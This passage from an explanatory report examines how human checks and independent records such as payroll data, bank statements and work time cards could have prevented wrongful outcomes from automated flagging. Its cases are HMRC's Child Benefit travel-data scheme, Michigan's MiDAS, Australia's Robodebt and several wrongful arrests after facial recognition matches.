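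Adding a second reviewer helps less when some false matches are hard for everyone to spot. If two people each accept 21 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 4.4 percent of them. Suppose instead that each accepts 54 percent of the hardest quarter and 10 percent of the rest, which still averages 21 percent. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, both will then accept about 8 percent.

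Requiring two reviewers to agree also leads to more genuine matches being rejected. If two untrained reviewers each accept 67 percent of genuine matches and judge independently, both will accept only 45 percent, so more than half will be rejected. Trained examiners should do better, but the EU's two-person rule for biometric identification could still lead to too many correct matches being rejected if both people only compare photographs. The second person would be more useful checking something the photographs cannot show, such as where the suspect was at the time.

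## Benefit and tax systems with and without a human check

Experiments with planted errors cannot show what happens when an agency adds or drops a human check on real payments. Britain's tax authority came close to testing this on Child Benefit. In a pilot, its staff checked flags against payroll records before acting. The authority dropped that step when it expanded the scheme, and restored it after thousands of eligible families had lost their payments. Michigan's unemployment agency allows another comparison, because its software decided some fraud cases alone and passed others to staff.

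### The Child Benefit pilot

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents don't have to confirm that they still qualify until the child reaches 16, so someone who moves abroad without telling HMRC can receive the money for years. HMRC began talks in 2021 about finding these people through travel records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

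Those records come mainly from airlines and other carriers, which submit passenger details before departure, so they include people who booked a flight but never boarded it. The Home Office warned HMRC that it could use the data to start an enquiry but not to establish where someone lived.

In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as a government posting abroad. Experienced compliance staff then checked the rest in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and tax. They cleared the flag if they found evidence of a continuing job in Britain. This took judgment, because PAYE also records occupational pensions, which people can draw from anywhere,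 and company directors can be on a British payroll while living abroad.

This check removed 527 people, or 12 percent of the original matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, stopped their payments immediately and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 2,245 of them (61 percent) ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other Child Benefit checks.

The other 1,411 were eligible and had lost their payments for a time. Even if everyone the payroll check removed was eligible, it protected only 527 of 1,938 eligible people, or 27 percent. The careful reviewers in the invented benefits agency cleared 80 percent of false flags. HMRC's staff were probably no less careful, but payroll records can't help self-employed or jobless parents.

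### The 2025 rollout

HMRC planned to staff the wider scheme with people who knew compliance work and had worked on tax credits, an older benefit. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. Operational staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC had no senior official responsible for approving such changes, and it did not formally assess the risk.

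HMRC also lengthened the letter it sent to anyone whose records showed a trip to the European Economic Area, a group it believes included most of the people affected. The new form had 14 pages and 73 questions, and HMRC had not tested it. Claimants had a month to reply and had to send bank statements, travel tickets, a letter from the child's school and medical records.

HMRC opened 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August and early September 2025, then sped up sharply. It became aware of trouble around mid-October, as calls increased. In the week beginning 20 October it still opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week, and it stopped only at the end of the month. By then it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

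The families flagged by mistake included one whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Others had cancelled business trips. The matching used only flights, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or train could appear to have stayed away.

Northern Ireland had the worst results. People there could fly out of the UK, return through Dublin and drive home across the border, which left no travel record. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them, or 90 percent, were eligible. An HMRC official told MPs that the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases there, which may have been too few to reveal the problem (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*).

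In October and November HMRC trained its new staff to run a simplified payroll check on the open cases. The check led HMRC to restore 5,327 payments automatically. HMRC also let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they were eligible.

### Why 54 and 38 percent are hard to compare

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check cleared.

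| | Pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The dropped check cannot by itself explain the fall from 54 to 38 percent, because both percentages include the people whom the check cleared, whether it came early or late. Other differences between the stages must account for the fall.

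The Home Office searched for absences in the previous 12 months during the pilot, but over five years during the rollout. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. A longer period can pick up people who went away and came back, and even claims for children born after the absence.

The standard of proof also changed. HMRC attributes the fall mainly to confirmation by telephone, which probably let some ineligible people through. It also considers the simplified payroll check less robust than the original and more favourable to claimants, so the true share of ineligible people in the rollout could be higher than 38 percent.

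HMRC may also have counted some eligible people as ineligible, because it ended the payments of people who never replied. Many had presumably left the country, but others may have moved house within Britain or put aside a 14-page form. The Detail reports that about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal, so even a completed enquiry could end in the wrong result.

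Dropping the payroll check increased the number of eligible people who lost money. If HMRC had checked payroll records before stopping payments, the 5,327 people it later cleared would have kept theirs. They make up 38 percent of the 14,156 people it had cleared or found eligible by April 2026. An early check might have spared somewhat more, because some people with jobs had probably proved their eligibility before HMRC reached their payroll records. In *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a Treasury minister told Parliament that HMRC could not completely separate the people it cleared from those it found eligible.

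The other 8,829 would have lost their payments anyway, because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries. That decision accounts for more of the wrongful suspensions than the missing check does, and HMRC had done the same in the pilot.

### Changing totals

HMRC's reported results changed several times. In November 2025 it told MPs that it had restored just over 3,600 payments. Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee, contains the latest totals and corrected figures for the earlier months.

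| Date | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 |
| December 2025, corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| April 2026, National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

Because of recording errors, HMRC had included cases that it had screened out before opening an enquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises a letter that Marks sent in March. The correction lowered the number of eligible people.

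Timing explains most of the remaining change. Eligible people had good reason to reply quickly, while HMRC closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February, after the time to reply had run out. The share of closed cases found ineligible was 8 percent in December and 41 percent in February, so the December figures alone would have made almost every flag look false.

The small differences since then come from reviews that claimants requested, known as mandatory reconsiderations. The National Audit Office treated 507 cases under review as undecided, but HMRC counted them as ineligible. As HMRC accepted some of these challenges, the ineligible total fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July, which was 39 percent of closed cases.

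### The redesign

HMRC resumed the scheme in March 2026. Staff now check PAYE and other internal records before HMRC writes to the claimant. Payments continue for at least a month while the claimant gathers evidence. HMRC suspends them only if the claimant does not reply, and then allows another month before making a final decision.

The first letter now has at most 15 questions and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. The Home Office data include ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. HMRC no longer pursues claimants in Northern Ireland who left the UK through the Republic of Ireland, or people whose child was born after the absence. HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case.

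By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. It found almost half of the closed cases ineligible, which Marks contrasts with 39 percent in the first rollout. The comparison favours the new process because the payroll check now removes people before they are counted. Excluding the people cleared by that check, 51 percent of the settled cases in the first rollout were ineligible. The results so far therefore don't show that HMRC has become better at choosing whom to investigate. The ineligible share may rise, as it did last time, as HMRC closes the cases of people who have not replied.

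The clearer improvement is that an eligible claimant who answers the first letter in time loses no money. This protection is cheap. At 2026–27 rates, a month of Child Benefit is about £117 for one child and £195 for two. Paying all 9,300 ineligible people in the first rollout for one more month would have cost between £1.1 million and £1.8 million if HMRC had recovered none of it. HMRC puts its savings from that rollout at £60 million.

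### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) did more than suspend payments. The judge described how it worked in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by claimants.

When an employer's wage report did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants contacted electronically had 10 days to answer, and those contacted by post had 14. If no answer came, the system recorded that the claimant had knowingly lied. Answering could be just as risky. The software could not judge intent, and some of the multiple-choice options led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

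MiDAS then demanded the overpayment and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state seized tax refunds and then wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants who sued, received a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She had not answered a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account, and she admitted deleting its emails and leaving its letters unread because she was no longer claiming benefits. So her silence was weak evidence that she had lied about a job two years earlier.

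Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings. According to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 cases that the software had decided alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the software had started and passed to an investigator.

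The better-known error rate of 93 percent, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), dates from when the state had reviewed only some of the cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that the state had found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 reviewed cases. For the software's decisions as a whole, 85 percent is the better estimate. Under the earlier rule for when to check a flag, using 85 percent instead of 93 percent raises the harm at which a check becomes worthwhile from £41 to about £62, which is still very low.

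The gap of 41 percentage points is weaker evidence for human checks than it looks. Michigan's agency did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have received those with better evidence. If the two groups of cases had been alike, the gap would mean that investigators multiplied the odds that a finding was right by about seven, compared with 4.5 for the careful reviewers in the invented agency. Michigan's staff are unlikely to have done better than those reviewers, since the judge found that staff could make fraud decisions with the same "logic trees", or branching rules, as the software.

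The groups are also hard to separate. A staff member opened the fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, another claimant who sued, but an automatic process decided them, completing the last stages within seconds. An agency witness nevertheless gave the opinion that an examiner had made the decisions.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The reversal still cancels a penalty of up to four times the debt.

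Investigators were a poor safeguard because they were wrong 44 percent of the time. Partway through its review, the agency published reasons for the errors, having examined 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had based the fraud finding on wages averaged over a quarter, the method that makes truthful reports of unemployment look false. It based another 15 percent of the reversals on information it obtained by contacting the claimant, and 7.5 percent on documents that had arrived after the decision.

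The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and the agency often had trouble getting these from employers. Some claimants whose findings were reversed may have worked in weeks when they reported no wages, but the agency had accused them without evidence that could show this.

Staff were also under pressure to find fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company the state had hired, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to make fraud findings. Instead of full automation, CSG proposed that the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so rejecting a flag would have been more work than upholding it.

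The agency's review also gives a rare measure of how often people appeal. Claimants had appealed 4,955 fraud findings, and the review covered another 62,784 that they had not appealed. Only about 7 percent of the findings had therefore been appealed, close to the one in ten assumed for the invented agency. The real agency later reversed roughly 44,000 of the findings that were never appealed.

Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The ban would prevent a repeat of the 40,195 automatic decisions. It may not prevent the investigators' mistakes, depending on what else the agency requires them to look at.

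### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, made the same averaging mistake as Michigan, but over a longer period. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, it divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, by the 26 fortnights in a year. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. Where the average was higher, Centrelink treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

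A hypothetical claimant earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. She earns nothing while out of work and reports this truthfully, so she is entitled to the full $500 each fortnight.

Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned $1,000 in a fortnight would be $900 over the limit, lose $450 of benefit and be entitled to only $50. Averaging therefore produces a debt of $450 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or $5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

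Averaging earnings over a year is accurate only if they are level all year, which is seldom true of people who have claimed unemployment benefits. It also wrongly flags more people than averaging over a quarter. Someone who works from January to March and claims from April to June would pass Michigan's quarterly test but fail Australia's annual one.

Under Robodebt, claimants had to produce payslips or bank statements themselves to remove a debt, sometimes from years earlier. Before the scheme, staff investigating a discrepancy could ask the employer for its payroll records, and the agency had legal powers to obtain them. If claimants could not prove what they had earned in each fortnight, the agency kept the debt it had calculated from their average income.

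Australia's Robodebt scheme miscalculated debts for more than 600,000 people, and some callers who wanted to dispute a debt waited on hold for eight hours, according to Ng. In November 2019, the Federal Court held in *Amato v Commonwealth* that the basis for raising the debts was irrational and therefore unlawful, according to *Technology and Public Law*, a chapter of Ng's book. A later public inquiry, the Robodebt Royal Commission, blamed "venality, incompetence and cowardice".

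As in Michigan, an official could not have found the error by rechecking the averaged figure, because only payslips, bank statements or the employer could show which fortnights a claimant had worked.

### A person or a payslip

The Child Benefit rollout shows the difference between these two kinds of protection more clearly than the Michigan case does, because people were involved throughout. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making and that staff decided manually to suspend payments. But the procedure called for suspension as soon as an enquiry opened, and staff in the rollout had little to consult except the travel match, whereas staff in the pilot also had payroll records. The difference between the pilot and the rollout came from independent data and from staff having time to check it.

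Judgment may still matter in reading the records. The simplified check cleared 22 percent of matches, while the experienced staff cleared 13 percent. Part of that difference may come from the longer search period, and part from ineligible people whom the simplified check wrongly cleared, such as someone who lives abroad and draws a British pension. HMRC could find out by fully investigating a random sample of the people the check clears.

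HMRC's £60 million of savings came from about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each. If 5 percent of the 5,327 people cleared were really ineligible, the simplified check lost about £1.7 million by clearing them. That is about £330 for each eligible person the check would have protected if HMRC had made it first. If 1 percent were ineligible, the loss would be about £64 per eligible person. Losing a month's payment and having to answer 73 questions could easily harm a family by more than £64, but the harm is less certain to exceed £330.

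An agency could also use software to clear flagged people by checking their payroll records. If the program can only remove people from the list, its mistakes cost the treasury money but do not harm innocent claimants. Staff could then spend their time on the people whom the records don't clear. In the Child Benefit scheme, these would include many self-employed parents and parents on benefits, who according to The Detail made up the majority of cases.

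Most of the reversed fraud findings in Michigan involved people who had been overpaid by mistake. Weekly wage records could have shown whether a claimant was overpaid, but not whether the overpayment was a mistake. Learning that requires asking the claimant and weighing the reply, which investigators could not do well while the logic trees decided which answers meant fraud.

In its Universal Credit trial, the DWP uses machine learning at an earlier point, to choose which claims to review. If the model raised the share of reviews that find a payment error from the reported 21 percent to 40 percent, every 1,000 reviews would find 400 errors instead of 210 and involve 600 people with correct claims instead of 790.

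The department could measure such a gain by also reviewing a random sample of claims, which would reveal errors that the model misses. It would need to count people who never replied separately from those whose records proved an error, and track how many claimants lost payments during a review but turned out to be eligible. HMRC took its pilot's 61 percent success rate as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments at once. When it used the same policy in the rollout, it stopped payments to more than 14,000 eligible people.

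## Arrests after a facial recognition match

American police have arrested people after a facial recognition match without looking for records of where those people were at the time of the crime, and sometimes despite evidence that the police had the wrong person. The record that clears an innocent person after a match is usually of this kind, such as a time card, a bank transaction or a licence plate camera reading. HMRC could similarly have used payroll records to clear thousands of parents it wrongly suspected of living abroad.

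### How a search finds lookalikes

A detective submits a picture of an unknown suspect. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the template of every face in a database, such as a collection of police booking photographs. It scores how similar each pair is and returns a ranked list of the most similar faces.

A facial recognition search can return a list of names even if the culprit is not in the database, in which case every name is wrong. Robert Dillon makes this point in his lawsuit, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). Police arrested Dillon in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's 300 miles from his home, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

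The police report put the match at 93 percent confidence, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). But a similarity score measures only how similar the software rates two photographs. The chance that they show the same person also depends on whether the culprit is in the database and how many other people are in it.

Suppose the software wrongly matches one in a million innocent people, the culprit is in the database half the time, and the software finds him in 90 percent of those cases. A search then has a 45 percent chance of finding the culprit, but the average number of false matches grows with the size of the database.

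| People in the database | Culprits found per search | False matches per search | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 1 million | 0.45 | 1 | 31% |
| 10 million | 0.45 | 10 | 4% |

The same match score could be fairly strong evidence in the smallest database and very weak evidence in the largest. A larger database is also more likely to include the culprit, but even if the largest always did, only about 8 percent of its matches would be correct. Poor images make matches less reliable. According to Dillon's lawsuit, an officer took cell phone pictures of the restaurant's security screen, and the software analyzed a low-resolution, partly shadowed face.

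Police often follow a match with a photo lineup, but a witness tends to pick the software's candidate because that person looks like the culprit, which is also why the software picked them. In Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, adds that police choose the other faces to resemble the candidate rather than the culprit. The ACLU (2024) made a similar argument to a federal court in a Detroit case.

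In the student lineup experiment described earlier, people picked the real man 2.7 times as often as the closest lookalike from the largest search. A lineup pick of that strength would raise the chance that a match from the 10-million database is correct from 4 percent to only about 11 percent. By comparison, if the culprit was certainly in town that day and only one in 1,000 innocent candidates was, a location record placing the candidate there would raise the chance from 4 percent to about 98 percent.

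### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to defraud banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. A West Fargo investigator ran the photograph from a fake card through Clearview AI's commercial face search software. The software returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, 50, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. West Fargo police shared her name with Fargo police, where detective Lucas Heck sought a warrant for her arrest.

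US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail. The match may not explain all of that time. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she acknowledges in her complaint that Tennessee was also dealing with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter.

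North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond she could not pay. She first appeared in court there on 31 October, but the detective did not know she was in the state until 5 December, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Bank records showed she had been in Tennessee during the thefts, and she left jail on Christmas Eve after 163 days in custody. In her complaint, she says that by then she had lost her home, car and belongings.

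In March 2026, Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted errors. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), he said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photographs of the thief. The mistake mattered because a thief can put anyone's photograph on a fake card, so even a perfect match to that photograph would not have shown who walked into the bank.

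Lipps alleges that a West Fargo investigator had the same lead and declined to seek a warrant (FOX 9, *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*). West Fargo police confirm only that they sent prosecutors no charges against her and lacked the evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their city. Lipps also alleges that Heck treated an unconfirmed lead as a positive identification and did nothing to check it.

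Fargo and Heck deny this and say investigators used other methods alongside facial recognition. But the city acknowledges that its police had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Lipps is seeking $10 million, and the city has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

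### Alain Vizcay Osorio

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a Texas driver's licence. The teller thought the licence was fake and refused to cash the cheque. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's cameras through facial recognition software, which returned a police booking photograph and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that both showed Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska.

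Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025, and he stayed in custody until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man tried to cash the cheque. He sued Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing.

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit proceed. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. Meredith held that the amendment forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He wrote that trusting the software without question was not very different from trusting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

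The ruling also concerned what Kilmer told the court that issued the warrant. An arrest under a valid warrant is normally lawful, but not if the officer obtained the warrant by making statements he knew were misleading or recklessly failed to check. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal news article, reports that Kilmer's sworn complaint attributed the identification to "investigative tools" and did not mention facial recognition. Nothing else in the complaint connected Osorio to the bank.

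Kilmer cited an earlier case in which officers had not verified information from an FBI file. Meredith replied that failing to check the FBI's work is different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result. He also refused, for now, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from many damages claims.

At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Meredith therefore decided that an arrest like the one Osorio describes would be unlawful, but did not decide whether Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Evidence that Kilmer investigated further could still change the result.

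### Jason Killinger

Jason Killinger was leaving the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 when security guards stopped him. The casino's software had matched him, reportedly with 100 percent certainty, to a man banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several forms of identification, including a driver's licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's.

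Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Richard Jager, a new police officer, then called his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that police could check his fingerprints. According to the article, Jager suspected that someone at the state's motor vehicle department had helped Killinger get a false licence, and Killinger spent several hours in handcuffs.

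Jager is one of the few officers in these cases to admit the mistake under oath. In January 2026 he testified that the arrest should never have happened, because a face match needs corroboration and he had none. A Reno detective had already compared body camera footage of the banned man with Killinger and seen they were different people. Court records show she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

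The casino's security director testified that about 10 percent of the system's alerts were false. A former guard said in a sworn declaration that the share was closer to half, and described up to a dozen false alerts a day with a similarity score of 100 percent. Jager says he made as many as hundreds of arrests after such matches. If police made 200 arrests without anyone first filtering out the false alerts, about 20 of the people arrested would be innocent by the director's estimate and about 100 by the guard's.

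Killinger's lawyers allege that Reno police have made thousands of unlawful arrests in this way, but no court has found that they did. The casino has settled with Killinger. His lawyers have asked a federal judge to rule, without a jury trial, that the city is liable for his arrest.

### The known number of wrongful arrests

In June 2026 the ACLU counted at least 15 people whom US police had arrested since 2019 because of a false match. By September Clare Garvie, a lawyer at the Policing Project, a research centre, put the number at 16 or more. Both figures are minimums because they include only cases that became public.

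Police do not always reveal that they used facial recognition. A Louisiana detective obtained a warrant for Randal Reid, a Georgia man who had never been to Louisiana, by attributing the identification to "a credible source", which was Clearview AI. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, the sheriff's office had obtained and withdrawn warrants against two other people for the same theft, and none of the affidavits mentioned facial recognition. Reid spent six days in jail and later settled for $200,000. Nate Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, says police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI.

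Courts have begun to deal with this secrecy. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *State v. Miles* that a defendant is usually entitled to basic information about the facial recognition search, according to EPIC, a privacy group that supported the defence. In Cleveland, a trial judge suppressed evidence from a murder suspect's home because police had relied on facial recognition without telling the judge who issued the search warrant. An appeals court reversed that order in September 2025 and sent the case back, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

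Even someone who knows about the match may want to keep the arrest private. In Jacksonville, Florida, police posed as children online, and a man sent them photographs of somebody else. Officers used facial recognition to identify the man in the photographs and arrested him. As in the Lipps case, the person in the photograph was not the culprit. His family lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) gives only his first name, Nick, to protect his reputation.

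The known total also can't give an error rate, because nobody has published the total number of searches or of arrests after matches. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be a small share of 100,000 such arrests but an alarming share of 200.

### Why the human checks failed

At least one person could have rejected the match before each of these arrests.

| Person arrested | Who could have rejected the match | Evidence against it | Rule or stated practice |
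|---|---|---|---|
| Lipps | Detective, court that issued the warrant | Bank records from Tennessee | No written policy in Fargo |
| Osorio | Detective, court that issued the warrant | Proof of work in Nebraska | A match is only advisory |
| Killinger | Casino guards, officer, sergeant | Driver's licence | No policy in Reno |
| Jalil Richardson | Investigators, two lineup witnesses | Time cards from work | Sheriff said a match was not enough |

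In 2025, before Richardson's arrest, a reporter asked Jacksonville's sheriff about the Dillon case. The sheriff said he would probably throw out of his office any officer who offered a match as probable cause. His office nevertheless used a match to pursue Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, on suspicion of selling a stolen car. The only other investigative step on record was a photo lineup. Richardson spent 86 days in custody and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denies that facial recognition was the deciding factor.

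Florence had a written rule that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy requires the investigator to establish through other evidence that the person matched is the culprit. Lipps alleges that West Fargo and North Dakota also forbid officers to rely on a match alone. But judges who sign warrants cannot apply such a rule if the affidavit leaves out the match.

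Some officers may also believe they have followed the rule because, besides running the software, they showed a witness a lineup or compared two photographs. But both steps rely on the same resemblance as the match, so neither corroborates it. A workable rule would require evidence unrelated to the suspect's face and make officers disclose the search, the other candidates and any evidence against the match. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

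Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, proposes regulating facial recognition software through a special kind of warrant. A judge who had to approve a search would at least know that police were using the software. But the judge's approval would not show whether a match was correct, so police would still need corroborating evidence before an arrest.

West Fargo's police appear to have used the match only as a lead. They had Lipps's name but did not find enough evidence to charge anyone, and stopped. If her account is right, the two forces had the same match, but only West Fargo's insisted on evidence.

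### Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams

Detroit adopted some of the country's most detailed restrictions on police use of facial recognition after its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driver's licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen the video, but not the theft, then picked Williams out of a photo lineup. He spent about 30 hours in custody. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on his behalf, officers later admitted that the computer's match was wrong.

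Under the settlement of June 2024, the city paid Williams $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. The department also agreed to train officers on the software's risks and to audit the cases since 2017 in which it had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

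The restriction on lineups would have prevented Williams's arrest, because police had no other evidence. It also addresses the weakness in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking in February 2023 after a match and a lineup. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail. A judge has since dismissed her lawsuit. Her arrest happened before the settlement, so it is not evidence that the new rules failed.

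A period without known wrongful arrests would not prove that they work either. Three such arrests in Detroit became public between 2019 and 2023. At that rate, the city would have about a 22 percent chance of going two and a half years without another even if nothing had changed. The audit could provide better evidence because it covers people who never sued. The department could also publish how many matches its officers rejected for lack of independent evidence, and how many charges after a match ended in dismissal.

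### The police case for the software

Police departments defend facial recognition as a source of leads when they have an image but no name. The Kentucky League of Cities, which represents the state's city governments, says in its model policy that the technology improves investigations and public safety, but accepts that a match does not establish probable cause. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office describes it as one of many tools.

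The New York Police Department reported that in 2019 its detectives made 9,850 requests for a facial recognition search and obtained 2,510 possible matches, 68 of them in murder cases. The figures do not show how many of the people matched were guilty, or how many of them detectives would have found anyway. To measure the software's benefit, a department would need to compare similar cases in which detectives did and did not use it, and count both convictions and people wrongly pursued.

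A search with many false matches can still be useful if detectives treat its results as leads. In the invented database of 10 million, an average search returns about ten people and finds the culprit 45 percent of the time, so detectives would have to check about 23 people for each culprit found. At two hours per person, that is 46 hours of work, which a police force would readily spend on a murder. It would be harder to justify in Osorio's case, where the bank never cashed the cheque.

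If officers arrested people before checking them, they would arrest about 22 innocent people for every culprit they found. Nick's family lost $45,000 after he spent one night in jail.

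## When a wronged person can claim at all

When an agency accepts that a flag was false, it usually restarts the benefit or cancels the debt, and pays back what it took. By then the person may have paid overdraft fees, lost a home or spent nights in a cell, and the refund covers none of that. To claim compensation for these harms, they normally need a separate legal ground, such as a breach of constitutional rights, a duty of care or data protection law.

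### Suing officials and cities in US federal court

Section 1983, a civil rights statute from 1871, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting for a state or local government. An incorrect flag is not in itself a violation. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that Porcha Woodruff lost her case because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff out of a lineup, and the officer did not immediately know of any evidence that ruled her out as an accomplice. A lineup that follows a face match may add little evidence, but it can still help make an arrest lawful.

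The plaintiff also needs a defendant who can be sued. States are immune from such claims in federal court, so plaintiffs there can seek damages from individual officials and cities but not from a state agency like Michigan's.

Officials can plead qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. Unless the violation was obvious, the plaintiff usually needs an earlier ruling on similar facts, and such rulings are scarce when the software is new. Defenders of the doctrine argue that officials should not pay for failing to predict what courts will decide.

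Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sued over Michigan's unemployment software, alleging that it cut off benefits and seized money without proper notice or a prior hearing. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let their claim against agency staff go ahead. The court held that any reasonable official would have known this was unlawful, even when a computer ended the benefits, because *Goldberg v. Kelly* and similar cases had long required a hearing first.

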